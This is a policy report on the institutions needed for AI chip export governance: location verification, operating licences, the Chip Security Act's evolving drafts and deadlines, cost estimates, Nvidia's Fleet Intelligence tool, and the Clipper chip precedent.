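# Building the institutions behind AI chip governance: how long it takes, what it costs and who would run them

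## What chip governance needs besides the chip

AI chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. A few firms, above all Nvidia, design the most advanced ones. The United States has restricted sales of these advanced chips to China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, enforces the restrictions largely through export licences, which are government permissions to ship a chip to a named buyer and place. Chip governance is the wider term for rules about who may hold such chips, where and for what purpose, and for ways to check whether owners follow those rules.

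BIS can examine a buyer before a sale but cannot reliably track where a chip goes afterwards, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). On 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending China more than $300 million worth of servers using paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, mapped other routes, including purchases by universities. Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled in total. In one estimate cited by AI Frontiers, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, put the number for 2024 at 100,000, with a range from tens of thousands to a million depending on the model's assumptions.

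### Mechanisms that report and mechanisms that enforce

One response is to build the check into the product with a hardware-enabled mechanism. This is a security feature in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) or its other software that helps verify or enforce a rule about where or how someone uses the chip. A covered chip is an advanced AI chip, or a system containing one, to which such a rule applies. The category of hardware-enabled mechanisms is broad enough that CNAS (2024) included both the security module in Apple's phones, which keeps out illegitimate firmware, and the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design with a back door into private data.

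Some of these mechanisms only report, giving an outside party evidence of where a chip is without restricting its operation. The leading candidate is delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification, which uses the time a chip takes to return a signed reply to work out the farthest away it could be. GPS would be more precise, but someone can fake its signals for about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A reporting rule doesn't have to involve the chip. A July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), also accepted periodic site audits and certifications by US-headquartered companies.

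Other mechanisms enforce rules, usually through an operating licence. The licence is a signed digital message, and chips designed to require it will not run, or will not run at full speed, without it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that contains the chip's identity, an expiry date and the signature of a regulator or treaty partner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a variant with a computation budget. When the chip has used up the budget, the owner must apply for more, and the authority may refuse.

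Officials grant an export licence to a company for a transaction, and a smuggled chip works without one. An operating licence goes to a machine instead, and somebody has to keep issuing it for as long as the machine is in use. CNAS (2024) proposed linking the two for shipments to places with a high risk of diversion. Early operating licences would be delivered by firmware update and tied to the terms of the export licence.

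The Chip Security Act is a reporting measure that would let officials locate chips but not disable them. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, in early December 2026, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Representative Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans a stricter bill next year that would require operating licences, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

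### The life of one chip

Suppose an American company sells a covered chip to a data centre in Malaysia, under rules that require both location checks and an operating licence. In this example, the location steps follow *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an implementation outline that builds on the IAPS report of the same name, and the licensing steps follow the proposals above.

**Manufacture.** The factory gives each chip a device key, a unique secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity. A certificate authority, an organisation that signs certificates stating that a key belongs to a named device or party, then certifies the device key. Trust in these certificates depends on the authority's root key, the key at the top of the chain of certificates. Anyone who stole the root key could certify fakes, so the authority keeps it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device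 that stores keys and signs with them without releasing them. The certificate authority must exist before the chip leaves the factory, and ideally the keeper of the chip registry should too. The registry is a database of each chip's serial number, buyer and place of deployment.

**Export.** The exporter screens the buyer and BIS grants the export licence. Both organisations exist today. Avellar (2026) acknowledged in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that delay-based checks reveal little during shipping and warehousing. This gap matters because smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The registry could narrow the gap by recording a date by which the chip should make first contact. Silence after that date would be a warning, provided that somebody is assigned to check for it.

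**Installation.** The data centre's staff install the server and set the firewall to allow the location checks. Most AI chips cannot run the network protocol themselves, so the server's ordinary processor relays messages that the AI chip has signed. The operator of the location service has to give the owner instructions, network addresses and a person to call when the connection fails.

**First location check.** That operator runs the landmark servers. A landmark server is a server at a known location that times a chip's replies in order to limit how far away the chip can be. The reply carries an attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its identity and the software it runs, which others can check. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the greatest possible distance is

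*D* = 200,000 × *t*,

where *D* is in kilometres and *t* is the one-way travel time in seconds, usually half the round trip. IAPS worked through two cases with real network data and a landmark in Osaka. For a data centre in Tokyo the one-way time was 4.665 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 933 kilometres and makes it implausible that the chip is in China. For one in Shanghai the time was 24.24 milliseconds and the limit 4,848 kilometres, a circle that takes in both China and Japan. A quick reply can clear a chip. A slow one proves nothing without further inquiry.

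**Licence renewal.** Before a chip's operating licence expires, a licensing body checks the owner's standing and the location record, then signs a new licence. The chip needs no internet connection, since the owner can load the licence from a drive. But if the licensing body is late, a law-abiding owner loses the use of the chip.

**Resale.** When the owner sells the server to another firm, the seller reports the sale, the registry records the new owner, BIS decides whether the transfer needs its own authorisation, and the licensing body screens the buyer. *Location Verification for AI Chips* includes a duty to report resale because a chip that changes hands is legitimately offline for a while, which gives cover for diversion.

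If a chip's replies begin to slow, someone may have moved it, or its new owner may have changed internet provider. Delay is only a rough guide to distance. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and about 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times further away. The operator therefore needs analysts already on staff to repeat the measurements over hours or days, study the signals' route, perhaps consult the internet provider, and flag the chip only if the pattern holds.

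**Inspection.** When a chip is flagged, someone has to inspect it. Avellar suggested either a visit or a video inspection, which is cheaper but which a smuggler can stage. In an end-use check, officials visit to confirm that an exported item is at the location and with the user named in the export licence. BIS could also send accredited private auditors, but there is not yet a system for accrediting them.

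**Withdrawal.** If the inspector finds an empty rack, the next step is revocation, which means withdrawing trust from a key or certificate, or permission from a chip or its owner, before it expires. Mobile networks do something similar when they refuse to register a phone whose serial number is on a blocklist of stolen handsets. Revoking the device key prevents anyone from using it to impersonate the missing chip. Tee and Happel warned in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a person with physical access may be able to extract the key. The licensing body can also refuse the next operating licence. Someone needs legal authority to make both decisions, and a different person or body should hear the owner's appeal.

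**Retirement.** If the chip had stayed in its rack, the owner would one day have reported it as scrapped. The registry would then have closed the entry, and the certificate authority would have revoked the chip's key so that it could not be used later in another machine.

### Five components

These organisations do five kinds of work: key and certificate management, measurement, licensing, revocation and audit. Key and certificate management covers everything from the root key to the device key. Landmark servers do the measurement. Licensing means issuing and renewing operating licences, which are separate from the export licences that BIS already grants. Revocation includes both deciding to withdraw and making the withdrawal take effect everywhere. Audit staff include analysts who interpret readings and inspectors who travel. The registry serves all five, and either the certificate authority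 or the licensing body could keep it.

| Mechanism | Keys and certificates | Landmark servers | Licensing | Revocation | Audit staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site audits and company certifications (reporting) | No | No | No | No | Yes, for every site in the scheme |
| Delay-based location verification (reporting) | Device keys | Yes | No | Keys only | Yes, for flagged chips |
| Operating licence without a location condition (enforcement) | Device keys and a licence-signing key | No | Yes | Keys and permissions | Yes |
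| Operating licence with a location condition (enforcement) | Device keys and a licence-signing key | Yes | Yes | Keys and permissions | Yes |

Reporting needs fewer components than enforcement, but the count understates the difference. An operating licence with no location condition doesn't need landmark servers, so it has four components, the same number as delay-based verification, yet a failure does more harm. A weekend outage of the location service would cause officials to miss that weekend's readings, whereas an outage at the licensing body while licences are expiring would leave its customers unable to use their computers. An enforcement scheme therefore has to meet a standard of reliability and fairness to owners from the start, while a reporting scheme can approach that standard gradually.

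### Demonstrations and services

Supporters of location verification often say that the technology exists, which is true for part of the system. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chip. Google tracks its in-house AI chips across its own data centres, Reuters reported in May 2025. Nvidia had privately shown its own version by that December, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). The company now says its Fleet Intelligence tracking tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

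A demonstration shows that a chip can sign a reply and that a server can time it. The H100 demonstration ran on rented Google servers, according to Transformer, so it did not require a landmark network. A service has to time signed replies every day from chips whose owners may be careless or hostile, and then act on the results. The plans for doing this lack detail. CSIS, in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, noted that the 2025 bill did not specify what enforcement would follow if users falsified the signals.

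Industry associations want validation at global scale before any mandate. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. That is a fair point about the chips, but the concern about scale remains because no prototype has tested the analysts, the appeals or the inspectors. A staged rollout that starts with high-risk exports would test them without waiting for years of review.

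### Why the published lead times disagree

Lead time is the time from the decision to build something until it works reliably at the required scale. Published figures for chip governance run from 180 days to about eight years. None of them is a measurement, and much of the spread comes from people counting different things.

The longest time estimates are for the chips themselves. Transformer reported, without naming its source, that major changes to chip architecture typically take two to three years. Critics cite this figure against the 180-day deadline, but it applies only if the mechanism needs a redesign, which delay-based verification probably does not. The figure also leaves out all five components. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an earlier expert estimate that full on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips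 would then need four more years to spread widely enough. Unlike most others, that estimate includes the time to replace old hardware, but it allows no time for creating a body to license the chips.

The 180-day legal deadline in the first Chip Security Act is not evidence of how long the work takes. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a legislative tracker's summary, exporters would have had to fit their products with location verification and start reporting diversion and tampering to the Commerce Department within that time. The deadline does not include time to hire people who can read the reports and visit the sites. A June text from the House Rules Committee (2026) gives the department a year for the final rule alone. Transformer also mentions an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, but that is for switching on features already in the chips.

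Avellar's report selects methods that look feasible in about a year. They rely on private companies and existing technology because BIS is short of money and staff. The one-year estimate excludes operating licences and includes no schedule for accrediting auditors or for the investigations that should follow a detected violation. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) also estimates one year, for operating licences delivered by firmware to existing chips with three common security features. That estimate covers only the time until chips could support the scheme. The firmware version also needs the same legal basis and licence-approval mechanism as a hardware version, and the estimate does not include the time to set those up.

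Chip governance therefore has two lead times. The silicon lead time ends when chips can sign a reply or refuse to run. The institutional lead time ends when the organisations behind them have the legal authority and trained people to handle the real volume of chips. Which one matters more depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, which sets the shortest possible lead time for the whole scheme. If the chips need only a firmware update that takes six months, building the organisations is very likely on the critical path. If the scheme needs new silicon, there may be years to build the organisations while the chips are developed.

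Some of the institutional work has to come before the chips are made. Ansari describes a design in which each chip verifies licences with public keys held in mask ROM, memory that can't be changed after manufacture. Under that design, the licensing body signs licences with the matching private key, so it needs to have that key secured, and rules about who may use it, before the first chip goes into production.

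## The legal mandate and the time it takes

Before anyone hires inspectors or buys servers, someone with legal authority has to decide which chips the scheme covers, who must comply and what happens to those who don't. In the United States, that authority would most likely come from the Chip Security Act. Its sponsors have rewritten it several times since May 2025, changing its substance as well as its dates. The latest full text gives the Commerce Department a year to impose a requirement that many companies could meet with site inspections or signed statements, without any landmark servers. The one-year deadline is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to build a location service.

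### From 180 days to a year

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the first versions in May 2025. The House bill, which PolicyRisk summarised, set a 180-day deadline for only one requirement, that every covered chip have location verification before export. Almost any software, firmware, hardware or physical measure would do if it verified location. In a stricter second stage, the Secretary of Commerce had a year to assess further mechanisms, including ways to check what a chip was computing and ways to alter the functions of illicitly acquired chips, and then two years to make the suitable ones compulsory. The plan relied on a network of trusted servers, which nobody had the job of running and which, CSIS pointed out, did not exist.

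The July 2025 draft moved the deadline to one year and listed four acceptable methods: periodic on-site audits or inventories, periodic certifications by US-headquartered companies that keep secure control of the chips, pings from a trusted landmark server, and any other method the Secretary judged able to verify location with significant confidence. The drafters also removed the checks on computing work and the methods of altering smuggled chips.

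In August 2025 Huizenga prepared a version of the act for that year's defence bill, but it was plainly unfinished. In that text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), the report on an assessment is due a year before the assessment. A bracketed note beside the record-keeping clause, which covers the chip registry, reads: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The act did not become law that year.

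The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new text on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The new text kept the one-year deadline but changed the test. The mechanism must enable "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable", as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). A company would no longer have to show where a chip is, only that it has not gone somewhere forbidden, which is an easier test for delay-based verification to meet. The IAPS reading for Tokyo was not enough to locate the chip, but it made a location in China implausible, and that may be enough under this wording.

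Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objected that "periodic" audits don't have to be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Commerce could require random audits in its rule.

### The June 2026 timetable

The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered on 28 June for the next defence bill, is the first version with intermediate steps. Commerce would start an assessment on the day of enactment. It would report to Congress by day 210 on the mechanisms it planned to propose, publish a proposed rule by day 270, and issue the final rule within a year.

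The requirement itself falls due within the same year. If Commerce used all the time available, exporters would have to meet the final terms as soon as they learned them. They would have 95 days to prepare from the proposed rule, or 155 from the report to Congress. An organisation that hoped to run landmark servers or accredit auditors would have to start spending based only on the proposed rule.

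Two duties in the 2025 texts are now optional. Those texts required reports of diversion, whereas Commerce now "may" include a duty to report chips whose status cannot be confirmed. It may also require enhanced mechanisms within two years of a later assessment. The first assessment is due two years after enactment, so this second stage could arrive four years after enactment or never. The registry is still optional, but Commerce could now demand information for it from anyone who designs, makes, sells, distributes or guards exported chips, not only from licence holders.

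The June text also may not be read as directing Commerce to mandate a kill switch or physical changes to hardware for location verification. The exclusion of hardware changes answers the objection that chip redesigns take two or three years. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and parties, which would allow the staged rollout that a new service needs. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, it may also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they place an undue burden on US competitiveness.

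| Text | Deadline after enactment | What must exist by then | Who must provide it | Methods that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 House bill | 180 days | Location verification on exported chips; reports of diversion | Exporters; licence holders report | Any that verifies location |
| July and August 2025 drafts | One year | The same | The same | Audits, company certifications, landmark pings, others that verify location |
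| March 2026 committee text | One year | A mechanism that shows whether a chip was diverted to a destination of concern | Exporters | Similar list, including audits and pings |
| June 2026 amendment | 210 days (report), 270 days (proposed rule), one year (final rule and requirement) | The same; reports of failed checks optional | Commerce for the report and rules; exporters for the mechanism | Audits, statements by approved companies, landmark pings, others that show no diversion |
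| Version reported on 4 December 2026 | Text not released | Location tracking or inventory monitoring | Exporters, under a Commerce rule | Text not released |

The company statements, which the June text calls "attestations", are a firm's promises that all its chips are accounted for. They are unrelated to the signed attestations that chips produce. An American cloud company could rely on such a statement for its data centres abroad, but the Malaysian buyer in the earlier example would probably need audits or pings, unless Commerce approved some other method. The term "trusted landmark server" is undefined, so Commerce would have to decide in its rule who may run one and how slow a reply must be to count as a failure.

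### Where the bill stood in early December

By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) links the late push for chip measures to a November scandal over Nvidia's leadership. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the measures for the first time, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

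Eastland wrote on 4 December that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach the measures, and that the bills had undergone "minimal changes". Her unnamed sources expected the text within days. They did not specify which earlier version they were comparing the bills with, so the June amendment, though the best available guide to the final terms, could still be wrong on the details.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so a measure included in one is likely to become law. Measures can still be removed, though, and last year a lobbying effort led by Nvidia and backed by the White House got a different chip bill taken out. If the Chip Security Act were also removed, it would lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

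Suppose instead that the president signs the June terms into law on 31 December 2026. The report to Congress would then be due by 29 July 2027, the proposed rule by 27 September and the final rule by 31 December 2027. These are legal deadlines, so Commerce could move faster.

### How fast BIS makes rules

Most US agencies must publish a proposed rule, collect public comments, respond to them and then wait, usually 30 days, before the final rule takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind BIS's work, exempts export controls from most of this notice-and-comment procedure. BIS can therefore issue an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately, and read their comments afterwards.

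The June amendment applies that exemption to the Chip Security Act but removes much of its benefit by requiring a public consultation, a report and a proposed rule. The remaining benefit is mostly protection from lawsuits, since the exemption also covers the usual grounds for taking an agency to court. This would probably make it hard for a company to overturn the rule for poor procedure, and also for a supporter of the act to get a court order against BIS for missing the deadline, so pressure to keep to the timetable would have to come from Congress.

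The time taken to issue recent chip rules varies widely. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, and BIS had a revised licensing policy in force by mid-January 2026, about five weeks later. But the rule only changed how officials judge applications they were already receiving.

The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, took much longer to remove. BIS issued it in January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. The time from announcement to effect, also a measured figure, was 18 months. There was little urgency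 to rescind a rule that was not being enforced, so this figure is a better guide to how long a low-priority change takes than to how long drafting takes.

The November rule that rescinded it also restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. Eastland reported that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed that part but did not say when, so it can't be used as a third measurement. A fast procedure can also harm the companies a rule affects. Holland & Knight warned that chip designers based in some countries, notably Israel, would face immediate disruption unless BIS had already approved them.

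Compliance can also come well after a rule takes effect. In April 2026, BIS gave chip designers in allied countries until the end of the year to meet an existing requirement (S&P Global, 2026).

None of these rules required a new measuring system. A chip security rule has to set technical thresholds and conditions for auditors as well as legal terms, and BIS has not written one like it before. Twelve months from enactment to final rule, the legal limit in the June text, is a reasonable planning allowance. The fast case is six months, which is an assumption about how quickly BIS could consult and draft. The slow case is eighteen months, based on the Diffusion rescission.

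For some buyers, BIS can act without waiting for Congress by attaching conditions to individual export licences. The November rule extended licence requirements to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain buyers. BIS could therefore already require location checks or audits as a condition of licensing a sale to an independent Malaysian data centre. The act would make such checks mandatory, including for exports that need no licence.

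### What the Congressional Budget Office counted

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates for Congress what bills would cost. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), dated 1 May, covers the March committee text and puts the extra work at BIS at the equivalent of ten full-time staff, each costing an average of $240,000 a year:

10 × $240,000 = $2.4 million a year.

The total for fiscal years 2026 to 2031 is $12 million, which would pay the full team for five years. CBO spread it as $1 million in 2026, $2 million in each of the next four years and $3 million in 2031. It estimated the staffing from what BIS told it about similar export controls. Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September with the bill still pending, so the first year's spending did not happen on schedule. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately from the act, and until then BIS would need to take people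 from other work.

CBO listed four tasks for the ten staff: finalising regulations, processing licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports for Congress. Its cost estimate therefore covers writing the rule and handling the paperwork. It does not cover a certificate authority, landmark servers, a registry, analysts to follow up slow replies or visits to data centres.

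Those costs do not appear on the private side of the estimate either. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act requires CBO to report when a bill's mandates would cost private companies more than a set threshold, which in 2026 is $214 million in a year. But exporters of advanced AI chips already need a licence, and the government has no obligation to grant one, so CBO does not treat a new condition for obtaining or keeping a licence as a mandate. If BIS required an exporter to issue device keys, pay for pings and send auditors to Malaysia, none of that spending would count toward the threshold.

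CBO found one private mandate. Companies that help to produce, sell or transfer the chips but don't need a licence would have to give Commerce information on request. CBO expected them to have the information already and put the cost below the $214 million threshold. The "Yes, Under Threshold" entry in the summary table therefore covers only the cost of answering these requests, not the full cost of chip security to industry.

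CSIS put the running cost of a landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The top of that range is more than CBO's figure for six years.

CBO's legal reasoning may also need review. When CBO published its estimate, the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement was still formally in force, although BIS did not enforce it. The November rule replaced it with narrower requirements, but the June amendment covers chips exported to any foreign country. A security requirement is harder to describe as a licence condition when the export needs no licence, so CBO might have to count it as a mandate if it made a new estimate for the final text.

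### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main trade group, opposed the act in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), published on 3 March. The association's president, John Neuffer, objected to blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The formal text was then still the May 2025 bill, which required location verification for every exported chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee adopted its revised text three weeks later. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga credited industry feedback and technical assistance from the administration.

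Foster, the act's co-sponsor, gave MIT Technology Review a different account of the industry's view. According to Infobae, he said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, told him in private technical conversations that of course they could comply. Foster added that the company never put anything in writing, and Nvidia neither confirmed his account nor answered requests for comment. His account is weak evidence on its own because it is one legislator's recollection and he has an interest in the bill's success.

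Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence. The company confirmed to Reuters that its Fleet Intelligence software can show which country a chip is in, but did not confirm whether it would work against smuggling. According to Eastland, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to adopt the software so that the US government could audit chip locations. Nvidia evidently believes it can collect the data, since it is making the software a condition for these customers.

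Another reason the association's objection is weak against the later texts is that they accept audits and company statements. Those may be expensive or easy to cheat, but counting servers in a building is feasible. The objection is stronger against delay-based checks on owners who try to cheat.

Under the June text, Commerce must choose techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so a method that matures six months later would have to wait for the second stage. With Fleet Intelligence in use before the president signs, Nvidia would find it hard to argue that location reporting was infeasible on that date. It could still argue that reports from its customers' own machines fall short of "reliable verification", and Commerce would have to decide in the rule whether they do.

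## Choosing who runs each part

The June text of the Chip Security Act directs Commerce to require a security mechanism but leaves open who would operate it. Four kinds of operator are plausible: the chip maker, a government agency, private firms that the government accredits, or a body that several states run together. The work could be split between operators, because the organisation best equipped to measure how quickly a chip replies may be the wrong one to decide whether the chip's owner loses a licence.

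### A service run by the chip maker

A chip maker already has much of the equipment. Nvidia installs the device keys, holds the root key above them and knows its first buyers, but it knows less about later owners. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that chips had reached China from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

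Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence on those keys. As Nvidia describes it, the customer installs an open-source program on each server. The program sends readings such as temperature, power use and faults to Nvidia's cloud service, and cannot change the server's settings. To check a GPU's identity, the program collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs. Another Nvidia service compares them with reference values from when Nvidia built the firmware and returns a pass or fail. The check runs daily or on demand. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* described a version of the software that determined location by timing messages to Nvidia's servers.

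Nvidia's rollout comes closest to a measured lead time for a location service. Reuters (2025), as relayed by TechInformed, revealed the feature on 10 December 2025, when Nvidia had shown it privately to customers but not released it. That month Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service that customers install themselves. Nvidia made it generally available, free of charge, in a technical post that TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) dates to 11 May 2026.

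Enrolment in Nvidia's chip-tracking tool was voluntary until the autumn. On 6 November Bloomberg reported that new cloud partners in Southeast Asia had to enrol, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it for BIS audits.

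So Nvidia took five months from the first report of private demonstrations to general release, and 355 days to announce a requirement. Both figures are measured, but they are minimums, because Nvidia has not disclosed when its engineers started and it already had experience of running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud. The announcement is also an uncertain end point. TecnoAndroid noted that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company disclosed no penalty for refusing.

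Nvidia needed no statute, budget or public tender, and it could offer customers access to its chips as an incentive. Official partners get preferred access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said his firm would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. No government agency can offer that incentive, although BIS can achieve much the same effect by refusing export licences.

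### What the rollout leaves unproven

Most of the 100,000 GPUs belong to operators who chose to join, which a smuggler would not do. For this reason, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that an opt-in tool could do much against smuggling. Nvidia's reported fleet is also smaller than the estimated 140,000 chips that smugglers took to China in 2024 alone, a figure cited in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

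A second gap is that Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper chips such as the H100 but can attest only the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. C4ADS found H100s and even older A100s moving along the trade routes it studied. For those chips, the service has to rely on reports from the server's software, which a dishonest owner could falsify because they control the server.

Even if chip owners are honest, Nvidia may not see the results of location checks. Tom's Hardware reported that the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer. The 30 November requirement may change that, but Nvidia has not yet explained how the checks will work in a BIS audit.

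The release notes for Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* show that its engineers designed it for fleet managers and are now adapting it. One version fixed duplicate serial numbers on GB200 chips, a fault that would have corrupted a chip registry. Another added inventory reports that Nvidia signs with its own certificate, which would help an auditor. A later version lets customers set the system to automatically remove machines that have been offline for a set period. That is sensible for a data centre, but an export officer would want to look at those machines. Nvidia does keep a record of the removals, and the machines still appear in inventory reports.

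The rollout is therefore good evidence that a maker can distribute a reporting tool to willing customers within a year, but it provides no evidence yet about customers who object.

### The maker's conflict of interest

A maker earns its money when it sells a chip, wherever the chip ends up. The risk of prosecution and of losing export licences gives it reasons to prevent smuggling, but finding a smuggled chip means admitting that its own screening failed. Senator Jim Banks said at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier chip bill, Eastland reported.

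Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company, show why outsiders want to check a maker's count. C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware. In the autumn of 2026 Huang said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. At the hearing he said Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked, and was still investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips. He also said he had not told the board or the government about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Nvidia has found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Both of Huang's statements about the chips could be true, but nobody outside the two companies can tell without the underlying records.

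Nvidia has since strengthened its internal oversight with a standing board committee on national security and export controls and a new chief compliance officer, who will report to the board as well as to Huang. They still answer to the company whose sales they check. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was unimpressed by what he had heard of the earlier arrangements and said the company probably had controls "like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

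Owners also object that a private company can stop doing business with them without a hearing. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has halved its list of pre-approved Asian buyers and told cloud providers that customers outside China must account for at least 51% of the computing they sell. An owner who thinks such a decision is mistaken has no public body to appeal to.

If a maker runs the measurements, BIS needs access to the raw readings, and an outside auditor needs to visit a sample of sites that the maker did not choose. The maker should also not decide who loses an operating licence. Because each maker would run its own system, BIS would have to compare results from several systems.

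### A government agency and the Clipper precedent

Unlike a chip maker, BIS can compel answers, refuse licences and penalise offenders, and it has records of who applied to buy what. It answers to Congress and, as far as the export-control exemption allows, to the courts. But it would have to build or buy nearly all the technical parts, and the ten extra staff in CBO's estimate would be busy with rules and paperwork.

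An agency-run system would probably start later than a maker's, even if both took equally long to build, because of how BIS is funded. If the president signed the act at the end of 2026, the next regular budget year would begin nine months later, on 1 October 2027. BIS could use existing funds or hire a contractor sooner, but it could hardly commit to a permanent service without an appropriation.

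The government has conflicts of interest too. The Commerce Department both promotes and controls American exports, and chip policy changes with the president's trade policy, as the quick change on H200 sales showed. Regulated companies also court the White House. Huang told senators that he had given $25 million towards its new ballroom.

Foreign owners would have a different worry, which is whether Washington could use the keys for something else. The US government faced that question in the 1990s with the Clipper chip. The National Security Agency developed Clipper in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls and data while letting investigators decrypt them. Each chip had its own secret key, *K*, made from two components:

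*K* = *K*₁ ⊕ *K*₂,

where ⊕ means combining the two strings of bits by writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match. One component on its own reveals nothing about *K*.

Two federal organisations, called escrow agents, each held one component of every key. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division. An investigator with legal authority for a wiretap had to apply to both. The administration announced the programme in April 1993 and named the agents in February 1994, so choosing two existing federal bodies took about ten months. Any plan to have government key holders in place within weeks of a law would require a much faster choice.

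The split between the two departments protected users against a thief or a corrupt official in one of them, but not against a change of policy, because both answered to the same president.

The design also failed to guarantee police access. With each call, the chip sent a Law Enforcement Access Field, a block of data that contained the call's key in encrypted form. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that only a 16-bit checksum protected this field. A checksum of that length has 65,536 possible values, so a user could try false fields until the receiving chip accepted one. The call would stay encrypted, and the components that the agents held would be useless to the police. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group that opposed the 2025 Chip Security Act, mistakenly describes the flaw as one that let outsiders in through the back door.

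Commercial rejection did more to end the programme. Only one commercial phone included the chip, according to the policy group, and support in the administration and Congress disappeared. Buyers who wanted encryption without a government key could get it elsewhere.

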